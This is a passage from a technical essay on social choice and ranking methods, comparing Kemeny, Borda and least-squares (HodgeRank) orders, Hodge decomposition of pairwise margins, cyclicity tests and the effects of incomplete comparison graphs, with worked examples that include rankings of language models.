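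The same rule disproves the third part. If the Kemeny order is ABCDEF, the Borda order cannot be CEAFBD, because E would score more than A and F more than B, so the last two alternatives in the Kemeny order would together outscore the first two. Yet this pair of orders meets both of the theorem's restrictions. The Kemeny winner, A, is above the Kemeny loser, F, in the Borda order, and the Borda winner, C, is above the Borda loser, D, in the Kemeny order.

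Even with these restrictions, the Borda order can differ considerably from the Kemeny order. If the Kemeny order is unique and no Borda scores tie, a given Kemeny order can occur with three of the six possible Borda orders for three alternatives, and with 11 of the 24 for four. With four alternatives, the two orders can disagree on up to three of the six pairs. Saari and Merlin show that no such restrictions apply to any other positional rule, such as counting first places, so any order it produces can occur with any Kemeny order.

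When the loops are strong, the Kemeny order can also jump from one rotation to another while the Borda scores hardly move. Saari and Merlin give an example with ten voters, of whom four rank A, B, C, four rank C, A, B and two rank B, C, A. ABC and CAB tie under Kemeny's rule, so C is either first or last. The Borda count gives ACB, with 12, 10 and 8 points. With a hundred copies of each ballot, one voter switching from ABC to CAB breaks the tie and puts C first, and a switch the other way puts C last. C stays second under the Borda count in both cases. When the result is this close, a committee should probably report the tie rather than trust either order.

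### How often the orders differ

None of these examples gives a frequency. Random ballots provide a benchmark that one can calculate exactly. Suppose a very large number of voters each choose one of the six orders of three alternatives at random. The margins Y(A,B), Y(B,C) and Y(C,A) then follow a normal distribution in which each pair of them has a correlation of −1/3. Applying the exact condition for three alternatives gives

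probability that the two orders are the same = 5/4 − (9/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.763

So the Kemeny and Borda orders differ in about 24% of such elections. When they differ, they swap one pair of neighbours, which by symmetry is equally likely to be the top pair or the bottom pair. The two methods therefore choose the same winner about 88% of the time. A majority cycle occurs in just under 9% of these elections, so most of the disagreements arise without a cycle, as in the five-voter profile.

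More alternatives make complete agreement less likely. The cyclicity ratio is the squared size of the cyclic component divided by that of all the margins. For random ballots, the expected squared size of the cyclic component is a fraction

(n − 2)/(3n)

of the expected total. This is 1/9 for three alternatives, 1/6 for four, and close to 1/3 for very many. (The ratio for the five-voter profile is 0.31, which is high for three alternatives.) Meanwhile the scores crowd together. With 20 alternatives, a typical residual is between four and five times the average gap between neighbouring scores, so the two methods will almost certainly disagree about some neighbours.

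The benchmark is probably too pessimistic for most elections, because real voters are not random. If voters lean towards a common order, the gaps in votes grow in proportion to the number of voters, while loops that arise by chance grow only with its square root. The two methods are most likely to differ on close contests between neighbouring candidates.

### Why right-or-wrong answers cannot separate the methods

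Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, ranked 20 language models with 72 methods. Each model answered four sets of 30 olympiad-style mathematics questions, attempting every question 80 times. They compared each method's ranking with the ranking by average accuracy, using a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties and equals 1 when two rankings are identical.

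With all 80 attempts, the average agreement on each question set was between 0.93 and 0.95, and between 19 and 34 methods reproduced the accuracy order exactly. HodgeRank, the least-squares method, had an agreement of 1.0 on the hardest set and on an easier one. The lowest agreement on each set was between 0.68 and 0.79, mostly from methods that weight questions by difficulty and from a few voting rules, such as variants of minimax and Nanson's rule.

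It would be easy to take HodgeRank's perfect result as evidence that least squares is accurate, or that loops are rare in practice. In fact it follows from the way the data become pairwise comparisons. Model i beats model j on an attempt if i is right and j is wrong, and they tie if both are right or both are wrong. Let r(i) be 1 if model i is right and 0 if it is wrong. The result of the comparison is then exactly r(i) − r(j), which is 1, −1 or 0. Averaging over all questions and attempts gives

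Y(i,j) = accuracy of i − accuracy of j

The margins are exact differences of scores, so the cyclic component is zero. Least squares returns each model's accuracy minus the average accuracy. The Borda count gives the same order. Kemeny's rule does too, except that it can place models with equal accuracy in any order. These results would hold even if the answers were random.

A smaller experiment fits this explanation. When Hariri and colleagues used only one attempt per question, 21 methods, including several based on voting and on graphs, all had an average agreement of 0.79 with the accuracy order on the hardest set. The agreement was low because there were so few attempts, which affected all the methods equally.

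The same identity holds whenever each judge sorts all the alternatives into just two groups, as when voters approve or disapprove of each candidate. It fails when a judge uses three levels, because a strict ranking of three alternatives has a curl of 1. The mathematics data could therefore produce loops if an analyst treated each question as a voter who ranks the models by how many of their 80 attempts were correct. A model that wins narrowly on many questions could then beat one that wins by a wide margin on a few, and the Kemeny and Borda orders could differ.

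## What each method returns when no consistent order exists

When judges only mark answers right or wrong, the margins have no cyclic component. The three ballots ABC, BCA and CAB produce margins that are entirely cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A by 1/3 each.

Kemeny's rule returns a tie between the three orders on the ballots. Each of them contradicts four of the nine judgements, while each of the other three orders contradicts five. The Borda count ties all three alternatives. Least-squares ranking scores every alternative zero, so the residuals equal the margins and the cyclicity ratio is 1. Kemeny's result depends on the direction of the cycle, because reversing all three ballots would make the other three orders win. The Borda count would still return the same tie.

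### A lopsided cycle

The margins in a real cycle are rarely equal. Suppose two voters rank A, B, C, two rank C, A, B and one ranks B, C, A. A beats B by 4 to 1, B beats C by 3 to 2 and C beats A by 3 to 2, so the margins are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 as fractions of the five votes.

Every order overturns at least one majority, and Kemeny's rule can overturn either of the two weakest, which are equally narrow. Overturning C's majority over A gives ABC, and overturning B's majority over C gives CAB. Each contradicts six judgements, so both are Kemeny orders. For A, C and B, the Borda scores are 6, 5 and 4, and the least-squares scores are 0.133, 0 and −0.133. Both methods return ACB, which isn't a Kemeny order because it overturns both narrow majorities and contradicts seven judgements.

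Both Kemeny orders put A directly above B, but C comes last in one and first in the other. The Borda order puts C in the middle. This is a sensible average of first and last, although majorities oppose both of the order's neighbouring pairs, A above C and C above B.

The squared margins sum to 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. The cyclic component is a loop of strength 1/3, and its squares sum to 0.333, so the cyclicity ratio is 0.333/0.44 = 0.76. The five-voter profile from earlier sections has a loop of the same strength but larger margins.

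| Ballots | Majority cycle? | Kemeny orders | Borda and least-squares order | Cyclicity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, BCA, CAB | Yes | ABC, BCA, CAB | All tied | 1 |
| 2 ABC, 2 CAB, 1 BCA | Yes | ABC, CAB | ACB | 0.76 |
| 3 ABC, 2 BCA | No | ABC | BAC | 0.31 |

### Reading the cyclicity ratio

For three alternatives on complete and balanced data, the ratio is

(curl)² / (3 × sum of the squared margins)

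If the majorities form a cycle, all three margins have the same sign around the loop, so the square of their sum is larger than the sum of their squares and the ratio is above 1/3. If there is no cycle, at least one margin is zero or has the opposite sign to the others, and the ratio cannot exceed 2/3. A ratio below 1/3 therefore rules out a majority cycle, and a ratio above 2/3 guarantees one. Between those values, the ratio alone doesn't show whether there is a cycle.

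A low ratio does not mean that the voters agree, because a divided electorate can have a lower ratio than a unanimous one. If everyone votes ABC, the margins are all 1, the loop has strength 1/3, and the ratio is 1/9. If half the voters switch to BAC, A and B tie, both still lead C by 1, and the ratio drops to 0. With n alternatives, a unanimous electorate has a ratio of (n − 2)/(3n), which approaches 1/3 as n grows. This happens because the margins are win shares. Average differences in ratings don't have this problem, because each viewer's ratings are already scores.

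### Loops that no triangle contains

The split into gradient and cyclic components is older than HodgeRank. Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, took it from methods electrical engineers use for currents in a circuit, with candidates as nodes and net preferences as currents. Jiang and colleagues further split the cyclic component, which matters when some pairs have never been compared.

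Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by 0.2, but A has never met C and B has never met D. Each alternative's win and loss cancel, so all the scores are zero and the margins are purely cyclic. However, the graph contains no triangle, so there is no curl to calculate.

Jiang and colleagues call this kind of loop harmonic. The harmonic component balances at every alternative, like the rest of the cyclic component, and also has zero curl on every triangle. The remainder of the cyclic component, called the curl component, is made up of loops around triangles. The gradient, curl and harmonic components are orthogonal to each other, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the margins.

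Now let A play C. The ring becomes two triangles, with curls

Y(A,B) + Y(B,C) + Y(C,A) and Y(A,C) + Y(C,D) + Y(D,A)

Adding the curls cancels the two terms for A and C and leaves 0.8, the total around the ring. At least one triangle must therefore be inconsistent, whatever the result of the new match. The harmonic component has disappeared because triangles now fill the hole in the ring. When triangles fill every hole in a comparison graph, margins that are consistent on each triangle are consistent everywhere. Currency traders rely on the same fact. If no exchange of three currencies yields a profit, neither does any longer chain.

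This guarantee applies to the sizes of the margins but not to their directions. If we take the earlier ring without the match between A and C, and add a fifth alternative E that loses to the other four, every triangle consists of E and two neighbours on the ring. None of these triangles is a cycle, since one neighbour beats the other and both beat E, but the ring is still a majority cycle. A check of the sizes detects it because the four curls still add up to 0.8.

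Jiang and colleagues suggest that if the inconsistency is mostly curl, close neighbours in the ranking are unreliable but distant alternatives are in the right order. In their example, gourmets cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first. The inference fails on complete data, where every loop is a sum of triangle loops, even one that runs from the top of the ranking to the bottom, so the harmonic component is always zero. It is safer to compare the residual on each pair with the gap between the two alternatives' scores.

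### When harmonic loops occur

Jiang and colleagues use random graphs to judge how common harmonic loops are. In these graphs, each pair of n alternatives has the same probability p of having been compared. Citing Matthew Kahle, they state that harmonic loops almost never occur unless p lies between 1/n² and 1/n. This range seems to be a mistake, because a large random graph almost always has no loops of any kind when p is far below 1/n.

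Kahle (2007), in *Topology of random clique complexes*, proved that harmonic loops almost always exist when p is between 1/n and 1/√n. Kahle (2012), in *Sharp vanishing thresholds for cohomology of random flag complexes*, made the limits more precise. The loops are almost always present from just above 2/n up to

√(1.5 × log n / n)

and almost always absent above that. The upper limit is roughly where the last compared pair without a common opponent disappears.

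For 1,000 alternatives, the range runs from about 0.2% to 10% of all pairs. If 1% of pairs are compared, we can expect about 5,000 comparisons, 4,000 independent loops and only 166 triangles. Each triangle can account for at most one independent loop, so about 96% of the loops are harmonic, and an analyst who checked only triangles would miss nearly all possible inconsistencies. Adding a few more random comparisons may not help much, because *Maximal persistence in random clique complexes* (2022) proves that some loops persist for nearly the whole range as p, the probability that a pair is compared, increases.

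The correction doesn't affect Jiang and colleagues' conclusion about Netflix. Some viewer had rated both films in more than 99% of the pairs, far above the upper limit of about 3% for 17,000 films. The correction matters for sparser data. With 1,000 alternatives and 5% of the pairs compared, harmonic loops would be unlikely according to Jiang and colleagues' range, but they are almost certain according to Kahle's theorems. These figures are approximate because the theorems describe very large graphs and real comparisons are not random. For instance, sports teams play mostly within their divisions.

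### Mistake, tie or real disagreement

Condorcet treated a cycle as a sign that at least one majority was wrong. For three candidates, he said to keep the two "most probable" majorities, meaning the largest. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) notes that Kemeny's rule, Split Cycle and several other modern methods agree with this, but that Condorcet was vague about four or more candidates. Young extended the idea by treating votes as fallible judgements about a true order. If all the judgements are equally reliable, the Kemeny order is the most likely one.

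Saari regards a cycle as a tie. In his example, 25 voters rank A, B, C, 23 rank B, C, A and 22 rank C, A, B. A beats B by 47:23, B beats C by 48:22 and C beats A by 45:25. Taking 22 voters of each kind together treats the candidates symmetrically, so these voters can be set aside. The remaining three voters with ABC and one with BCA prefer A to B by 3:1, A to C by 3:1 and B to C by 4:0, which gives the order ABC. Condorcet's instruction gives the same order, because it drops the weakest majority, which is C's over A.

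Jiang and colleagues distrust the scores when the cyclic component is large, so they would be more hesitant to report any order. In Saari's example, the cyclicity ratio is 0.99 and the Borda scores are 72, 71 and 67. If one voter switched from ABC to BAC, B would move ahead of A. Two methods agree on ABC here, but the evidence for putting A first is very weak.

### Adding voters who cancel out

A simple way to distinguish Condorcet's reading from Saari's is to add six voters to the five-voter profile, two with each of the ballots ACB, CBA and BAC. These six voters form a pure cycle in the opposite direction.

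| Electorate | A against B | A against C | B against C | Kemeny order | Borda scores of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 3:2 | 3:2 | 5:0 | ABC | 6, 7, 2 |
| Added six | 2:4 | 4:2 | 2:4 | ACB, CBA and BAC tie | 6, 6, 6 |
| All eleven | 5:6 | 7:4 | 7:4 | BAC | 12, 13, 8 |

With the newcomers included, Kemeny's rule ranks B first instead of A. Under the Borda count, all three scores rise by six, so the order remains BAC. The cyclicity ratio falls from 0.31 to 0.02 because the new loop almost cancels the old one.

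Saari's supporters can argue that the six voters have no collective preference. Renaming A as C, C as B and B as A leaves the same set of ballots, so any reason they provide for ranking B above A is equally a reason for ranking A above C and C above B. On this view, these ballots should not decide who wins. *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (Saari, 1999) shows how to construct every three-candidate profile on which the Borda and Condorcet winners differ.

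*A 100-voter Condorcet election example* (Smith, 2014) gives a version in which the electorate already includes the balanced groups. Of the 100 voters, 35 submit the ballot ABC. The ballots BAC, BCA and CAB have 21 voters each, and ACB and CBA have one each.

A beats both B and C by 57:43. Suppose we remove 21 voters from each of the groups ABC, BCA and CAB, and one from each of ACB, CBA and BAC. These 66 voters treat the candidates symmetrically. Of the remaining 34, 14 rank A, B, C and 20 rank B, A, C, so B now beats A by 20:14 and C by 34:0. B wins the Borda count both before and after the removal.

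A defender of majorities can answer that a group of voters whose rankings balance out across three candidates can still have a majority preference between two of them. Four of the six voters added to the five-voter election prefer B to A, and it would be strange not to count their votes on this question. B passes A under Kemeny's rule because the added voters turn a 3:2 majority for A into a 6:5 majority for B, not because of a quirk in the rule.

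The defender might add that the original five ballots contain no balanced group to remove, so their cyclic component is only an algebraic residue. This second reply is weaker, because if removing a balanced group never changes the result, adding one can't change it either. The eleven-voter election has a clear majority order, BAC, so anyone who accepts cancellation in Smith's election and respects that majority order must also put B first in the five-voter election. The dispute is still about whether the six voters count as evidence about A and B.

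Saari objects that Kemeny's rule removes only part of the cyclic component of the margins, and he makes the same objection to Dodgson's rule. Dodgson's rule chooses the candidate who can become a Condorcet winner with the smallest change to the margins. Thomas Ratliff proved that with four or more candidates, Dodgson's winner can come anywhere in the Kemeny order, even last. Saari attributes this to the cycles that both methods leave in place. He adds that Arrow's impossibility result disappears if the margins have no cyclic component. But this condition also excludes an electorate in which everyone votes ABC, even though that profile is not paradoxical.

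### Cancelling votes instead of ballots

In *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm*, Atkinson, Ganz and colleagues treat each pairwise vote as an arrow from the preferred alternative to the other. They interpret a loop of arrows as a collective tie and remove as many votes in loops as possible. The remaining votes contain no loop, so they determine a partial order, in which some pairs may stay unranked. If there are several ways to remove the maximum number of votes, the method combines the resulting orders, which never conflict.

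In the five-voter profile, the balance of wins minus losses is 2 for A, 4 for B and −6 for C. Removing a loop takes one win and one loss from each alternative in it, so the balances don't change. The smallest set of votes with these balances is two for A over C and four for B over C. The method removes the other nine votes and ranks A and B above C, but does not rank A against B.

In the lopsided cycle, the only votes left are two for A over B. This leaves C unranked, which is consistent with both Kemeny orders and the Borda order. In the pure cycle, no votes are left.

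Kemeny's rule instead discards as few pairwise votes as possible, which is four in the five-voter profile. The partial order seems the more faithful summary when the reader can accept unranked pairs, but it is of little use to an electorate that has to choose between A and B.

### The Netflix study

Jiang and colleagues tested their approach on the Netflix Prize data, which contain the ratings of about 480,000 customers over 74 months. They used six of the 25 films that had ratings in every month, three whose average rating had drifted down over the period and three whose average had drifted up. A plain average would combine ratings from months in which viewers may have used the scale differently, so they compared two films only when the same customer had rated both in the same month. Every pair of films had such ratings, so the comparison graph was complete and any inconsistency had to be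 curl.

In the journal version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues give cyclicity ratios of 0.77% for differences in ratings, 1.15% for log ratios and 0.30% for win shares, so the scores account for about 99% or more of the squared margins in every case. The preprint gives the same numbers without labelling them as percentages, and reading them as proportions would wrongly imply that the scores explain very little. A proportion of 1.15 is impossible because the cyclic component is what an orthogonal projection removes from the margins, so it cannot be larger than the margins.

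The other results for win shares confirm this. Only the two relative curls for *Witness* and *October Sky* exceeded 1, at 3.6 and 4.1. If the ratio had been 0.30 and the pairs had roughly equal weight, a typical curl would have been about 0.3. Many more relative curls would then have exceeded 1, because several pairs of films have scores less than 0.1 apart.

The two large relative curls come from small loops. The scores of *Witness* and *October Sky* differ by only about 0.004, so a loop of strength about 0.015 outweighs the gap. The low cyclicity ratio mostly reflects the big, consistent margins between the popular films and the unpopular ones. A good overall fit is therefore weak evidence for the order of neighbours with nearly equal scores, and an analyst should report both the cyclicity ratio and the relative curls.

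### Testing for a common order

Jiang and colleagues don't say how large a cyclicity ratio has to be before the scores become worthless. One benchmark is the ratio that coin flips would produce. Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, build a test called SigRank on this idea:

1. Fit least-squares scores and calculate the share of the squared margins that they explain, which is 1 minus the cyclicity ratio.
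2. Keep the comparison graph, the weights and the sizes of the margins, but choose the direction of every margin by a fair coin flip.
3. Repeat the flips many times, or go through every possible combination. The p-value is the proportion of cases in which the scores explain at least as much as they do in the real data.

On complete and balanced data, choosing the sign of each pairwise margin by coin flip gives an average cyclicity ratio of 1 − 2/n for n alternatives, which is 0.33 for three and 0.8 for ten. The five-voter profile's ratio of 0.31 is about what chance would produce, and six of the eight possible combinations of signs give a ratio that low or lower (p = 0.75). With ten alternatives, the same ratio would be strong evidence of a common order.

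Luo and Liu give an example with five alternatives in which eight of the ten pairs have met twice. When the same alternative wins both meetings of each pair and the results contain no cycle, the least-squares scores explain 86% of the squared margins. Only 28 of the 65,536 combinations of signs do as well, so p is about 0.0004. When they change some of the winners to create several incompatible cycles, the scores explain 6% and p is 0.90. If coin flips decided the winners, the scores would explain 25% on average. Least squares returns scores that look like a ranking in both cases.

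If each pair has met exactly once and there are no draws, the test amounts to counting cycles of three. Since a cyclic triple has three times the curl of an ordered one, c cyclic triples give

cyclicity ratio = (n − 2)/(3n) + 16c / (n²(n − 1))

The number of circular triads therefore ranks such results in the same order as the cyclicity ratio. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced this count in 1940, and psychologists and statisticians have traditionally used it.

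A small p-value in SigRank shows that the scores explain some of the results, but not necessarily most of them. Singh and Davidov's tests, which found persistent cycles in basketball results, start from the opposite assumption, that scores explain everything apart from noise, and check for loops too large for noise to explain. Both tests can reject their starting assumptions for a league that has good and bad teams as well as a few awkward match-ups. A large p-value in SigRank is also inconclusive, because there may be too little data. Luo and Liu applied SigRank to Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two AI models. It agreed with the Bradley–Terry model on a comparison involving LLaMA but gave contrasting evidence on one involving Pythia, so they advise caution about the second ranking.

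SigRank isn't well suited to ballots. It assumes that, without a common order, the direction of each comparison is an independent coin flip. But the comparisons on one ballot aren't independent, because a voter who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. Even if every voter chooses a ranking at random, the expected share of the cyclic component is (n − 2)/(3n), exactly a third of the average for coin flips. A small p-value might mean only that each voter is consistent, not that voters agree.

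### Models that include the loops

The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a cycle, so a cycle in the data distorts the fitted scores. Okahara and colleagues point out that this distortion is worse for wins and losses than for point differences. The fit still recovers the gradient component from point differences if the design is complete and balanced, but from wins and losses it recovers the closest set of Bradley–Terry probabilities, whose order can differ from that of the gradient component.

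In the earlier example, 100 voters preferred B to A by 55:45, B to C by 90:10 and A to C by 99:1. On complete and balanced data, the Bradley–Terry model always ranks the alternatives by total wins, so it puts B first with 145 against A's 144. Least squares on the log odds puts A first. Both fits are valid, but treating the Bradley–Terry scores as the gradient component of the log odds would wrongly put B first.

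Okahara and colleagues therefore estimate the loops along with the scores. In their model, the log odds that i beats j are the sum of three parts:

- a difference of scores
- a curl component
- the effect of known features of the pair, which may itself contain both score differences and loops

The method is Bayesian, with a prior that shrinks most loops towards zero but keeps strong ones, so the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance whether cycles exist. Because the model covers every possible pair, including pairs that were never compared, it has no harmonic component.

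The output includes the probability that the alternatives satisfy weak, moderate or strong stochastic transitivity. It also includes a ranking in blocks, which separates alternatives only as finely as the evidence allows, and a graph of the pairs in which one alternative is credibly stronger. Both remain meaningful when no single order fits, and both limit the expected proportion of wrong directions. With enough data from a pure three-way cycle, the ranking should put all three alternatives in one block, while the graph still shows which alternative tends to beat which.

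In simulations, the model recovered both the scores and the loops accurately. Okahara and colleagues also applied it to two datasets on animal dominance, where it separated the cycles that known features could explain from those they couldn't. Estimating the loops as well as the scores requires a lot of data, however, because ten alternatives have 36 independent loops and only 9 independent score differences. When most pairs have met only once or twice, the prior will largely determine the estimated loops, and the analyst should check whether the conclusions change under a different prior.

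## What happens when comparisons are missing or uneven

The Borda count and least squares agree on complete and balanced data, but a few gaps in the comparison graph are enough to separate them. Suppose four alternatives have only three results between them, each based on 100 comparisons:

| Pair | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 60:40 | 0.2 |
| B against D | 90:10 | 0.8 |
| C against D | 70:30 | 0.4 |

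Nobody has compared A with C, A with D, or B with C.

### Filling the gaps

Total votes are no longer a fair measure. A and D each have 40 votes, but A won them in 100 comparisons and D in 200. The simplest fix is to divide each alternative's votes by its number of comparisons. The average shares are then 0.75 for B, 0.70 for C, 0.40 for A and 0.20 for D, so the order is BCAD. Adding up each alternative's margins gives the same order.

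Least squares returns BACD. The three results contain no loop, so the scores can match every margin exactly. If D is at 0, then C is at 0.4, B is at 0.8, and A is 0.2 below B, at 0.6. A ranks above C even though it lost its only comparison, because it took 40% of the votes against B, which beat D by 90:10. C was compared only with D, which it beat by 70:30.

The methods treat missing pairs differently. Adding up margins counts each of them as a tie. Using average shares means assuming that an alternative would do as well against the opponents it hasn't met as against those it has. Least squares fills each gap with the difference between the two scores, which is 0.2 for A over C, 0.6 for A over D and 0.4 for B over C. These filled-in margins leave no residual, so they don't change the fit. In the completed table, the margins add up to 1.4 for B, 0.6 for A, −0.2 for C and −1.8 for D, which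 gives BACD again. When all the compared pairs have equal weight, least squares is therefore the Borda count applied to a table whose gaps are filled with the least-squares predictions.

Sports analysts call this a correction for strength of schedule. *The Massey's method for sport rating* (2017) reports that, under Massey's version, the teams below the leaders are a mix of those that did well on an easy schedule and those that did less well on a hard one. *Bayesian Inference of Natural Rankings in Incomplete Competition Networks* (2013) projects a final number of wins for each American college football team, which also separates teams with equal records by the strength of their opponents.

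Kemeny's rule does not estimate the missing comparisons. Five orders tie because each agrees with all three majorities: BACD, BCAD, BCDA, CBAD and CBDA. No chain of majorities leads from A to C or from C to A, so the only reason to put A ahead of C is the sizes of the margins.

### A win that costs a place

If A now meets D and wins by 60:40, A's average share rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and Kemeny's rule drops the two orders that had D above A. Under least squares, however, A's lead over D shrinks from 0.60 to 0.33. C still leads D by 0.40, so A falls from second place to third despite its win, and the order becomes BCAD.

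There are now two estimates of the gap between A and D. The direct result gives 0.2, and the chain through B gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The chain has two links, each with its own error, so it gets half the weight of the direct result:

(2 × 0.2 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.33

To stay ahead of C, A had to beat D by more than 65:35.

Lowering A's score after it beats D by 60:40 is a correct use of the evidence, because the earlier results implied that A would win by 80:20. But it is hard to defend as a way of rewarding success, because A would have done better not to play. Average shares have the opposite fault, since an alternative can raise its average by facing weak opponents.

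The objection is much weaker when the schedule is fixed. If the number of comparisons for each pair stays the same, extra votes for A against D can never cause another alternative to overtake A. The extra votes raise the right-hand side of A's normal equation and lower that of D's. Every other score changes by a weighted average of its neighbours' changes, so no score can rise by more than A's. A draw with D would have left A only 0.2 ahead of D, so if the two have to meet, A should still try to win. The problem remains where competitors can choose their opponents.

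Whether A loses second place also depends on the scale. With log odds instead of win shares, the same 60:40 win leaves A 0.87 ahead of D and C 0.85 ahead of D, so A narrowly keeps second place.

### Uneven numbers of comparisons

Even when every pair has been compared, the result can depend on how many comparisons each pair has. In the five-voter profile (three ballots ABC, two BCA), least squares puts B ahead of A. Suppose ten more people compare only A and B, and favor A by 6:4. The tally for that pair goes from 3:2 to 9:6, but the margin stays at 0.2.

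Least squares spreads the inconsistency around a loop in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons for each pair. A and B now have 15 comparisons and the other pairs have 5 each, so the residual for A and B falls from 0.333 to 0.143. That is less than the margin of 0.2, so A moves ahead of B. The two would tie if they had 10 comparisons.

The Borda count can be extended to this case in at least two ways, and they rank A and B differently. Averaging over pairs puts B ahead of A, 0.70 to 0.60, as before. Pooling all the votes puts A ahead, with 12 out of 20 to B's 11 out of 20. Kemeny's rule returns ABC with or without the extra voters.

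### Two axioms that conflict

Two axioms help describe the dispute over A and C in the four-way example. The first, independence of irrelevant matches, requires that the order of two alternatives not depend on comparisons between other alternatives. Adding up margins satisfies this axiom because each total depends only on the alternative's own results, but least squares violates it. If B had beaten D by only 60:40, least squares would have put C well ahead of A, although neither took part in that comparison.

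The other axiom is self-consistency, which Chebotarev and Shamis introduced in 1997. It applies to two alternatives, i and j, with the same number of comparisons. If i's results are at least as good as j's, against opponents at least as strong, then i must not rank below j. If any of those results is better or any of those opponents stronger, i must rank above j. The method's own scores determine which opponents are stronger.

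Csató (2016), in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, proved that no scoring method satisfies both axioms. His proof uses only four players in a ring: A plays B, B plays C, C plays D and D plays A. D beats C, and the other three matches are draws.

1. A and C have the same opponents, B and D. Both drew with B, but A drew with D and C lost, so A must rank above C.
2. B and D have the same opponents, A and C. Both drew with A, but D beat C and B only drew, so D must rank above B.
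3. Suppose B ranks level with A or higher. A drew with B and D, while B drew with A and C. Since B is at least as strong as A, and D is then stronger than C, A has the same results against stronger opponents and must rank above B. That is a contradiction, so A ranks above B.
4. Now let C beat D instead. The same argument with the players' roles exchanged puts B above A.

Least squares gives A 0.125 and B −0.125 in the first case and the reverse in the second. Only the match between C and D has changed, so the least-squares order of A and B depends on a match that involved neither. Adding up margins ties A and B at zero in both cases.

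The theorem holds even if every player has the same number of matches, no two players meet more than once and the only results are wins, draws and losses. It does not apply to a full round robin, where the Borda count and least squares give the same ranking and satisfy both axioms. Csató also shows that adding up margins violates self-consistency only because it gives no extra credit for equal results against stronger opponents. Adding up margins does satisfy a weaker version of self-consistency that drops this requirement.

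Csató finds self-consistency harder to dispute than independence. González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann (2014) had already studied the axioms for tournaments with any number of matches per pair, and wrote that when players have different opponents, independence is "a property one would rather not have". That seems right, since an opponent's strength is relevant and can be judged only from the opponent's other matches. But self-consistency doesn't settle the original dispute, because A had a worse result than C but against a stronger opponent, and the axiom doesn't cover such cases. Least squares ranks A above C because it also assumes that margins add up along a chain.

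Least squares still has a limited form of independence when all members of a group have faced any given outside opponent the same number of times, as in a division whose teams all play the same outside teams equally often. Matches between outsiders then don't affect the order within the group, and matches within the group don't affect the order of the outsiders.

### Two level halves of a season

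In *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments* (2017), Csató proves that self-consistency also conflicts with order preservation, which requires that if tournaments rank two players in the same order, merging the tournaments keeps that order. The two properties conflict even if all players have played equally often in each tournament.

A small example shows how this can happen. In the autumn half of a season, A plays B, B plays C, C plays D and D plays A, and every match is a draw. In the spring, A and B both lose to C and beat D. Least squares rates A and B level in each half, but puts B 0.17 ahead over the whole season. C is strong and D is weak in the spring, so B's autumn draw with C counts for more than A's draw with D.

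Least squares loses a property resembling reinforcement when the schedule is incomplete. Ranking by total margin keeps it, because the totals from separate tournaments can be added together. Whether the loss is a fault depends on why one wants the property. It is natural to want it when the two sets of results come from separate electorates, each entitled to its own verdict, but much less so when the second set contains new information about the first.

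### A compromise between the two

Generalized row sum, which Chebotarev proposed in 1989, allows the analyst to choose the size of the correction for opponents. Its scores x solve

x(i) + ε × sum over j of w(i,j) × (x(i) − x(j)) = c × (wins minus losses of i)

where c is the same for every alternative and does not affect the order. With ε = 0 the ranking depends only on wins minus losses. As ε grows without limit, the ranking approaches that of least squares. On complete and balanced data, every value of ε gives the same order.

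Chebotarev suggested that ε should not exceed 1/(m(n − 2)), where m is the largest number of comparisons for any pair. If each set of 100 votes in the original four-way example counts as one comparison, the limit is 0.5. A passes C only when ε is above 1.5, so within the recommended range C stays ahead, as it does when ranked by average share.

### How the graph determines reliability

Least squares gives a unique set of scores only if the comparison graph is connected. Some connected graphs are much better than others, and one can calculate the difference exactly. Assume that every comparison contains independent noise with variance σ². Then

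variance of s(i) − s(j) = σ² × R(i,j)

where R(i,j) is the effective resistance between i and j. To find it, imagine each comparison as a one-ohm resistor between two alternatives and measure the resistance from i to j. Links in a chain add their resistances. Parallel routes add their conductances, which are the reciprocals of the resistances.

The formula follows from the normal equations, L s = b, where L is the graph Laplacian and b lists wins minus losses. Noise in the votes gives b the covariance matrix σ²L. Solving for the scores multiplies this matrix on both sides by L⁺, the pseudoinverse of L, which leaves σ²L⁺. The variance of a difference is then σ² times

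L⁺(i,i) + L⁺(j,j) − 2L⁺(i,j)

which is also the formula for effective resistance. Xu and colleagues use the same expression, with a small regularising term, in their formula for the uncertainty of the next vote on a pair.

In the four-way example, each link has 100 comparisons and therefore a resistance of 0.01. A and C are three links apart, so R(A,C) = 0.03. A vote coded as +1 or −1 has a variance of at most 1, so A's lead of 0.20 over C has a standard error of at most 0.17. After A plays D, C leads A by 0.07, with a standard error of at most 0.13. Neither order has strong support, and reporting the standard errors would make the reversal less surprising.

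The same budget can produce very different standard errors. Suppose there are 16 alternatives and 120 comparisons to spend.

| Design | Largest effective resistance | Largest standard error, with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair once | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| One fixed alternative against each of the others, 8 times | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| A chain, with each neighbouring pair 8 times | 1.875 | 1.37 |

If only one comparison joins two groups of alternatives, the resistance between any member of one group and any member of the other is at least 1, however many comparisons there are within each group. Any judgement between members of different groups is then no more reliable than a single vote.

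### Which pair to compare next

One more comparison of i and j reduces the resistance between them from R to R/(1 + R), so comparing a pair that is already closely linked achieves little. In the original four-way example, the best pair to add was A and C, the two ends of the chain. Another 100 comparisons of A and C would have cut R(A,C) from 0.03 to 0.0075, while adding them between A and D would have cut R(A,C) only to 0.0167.

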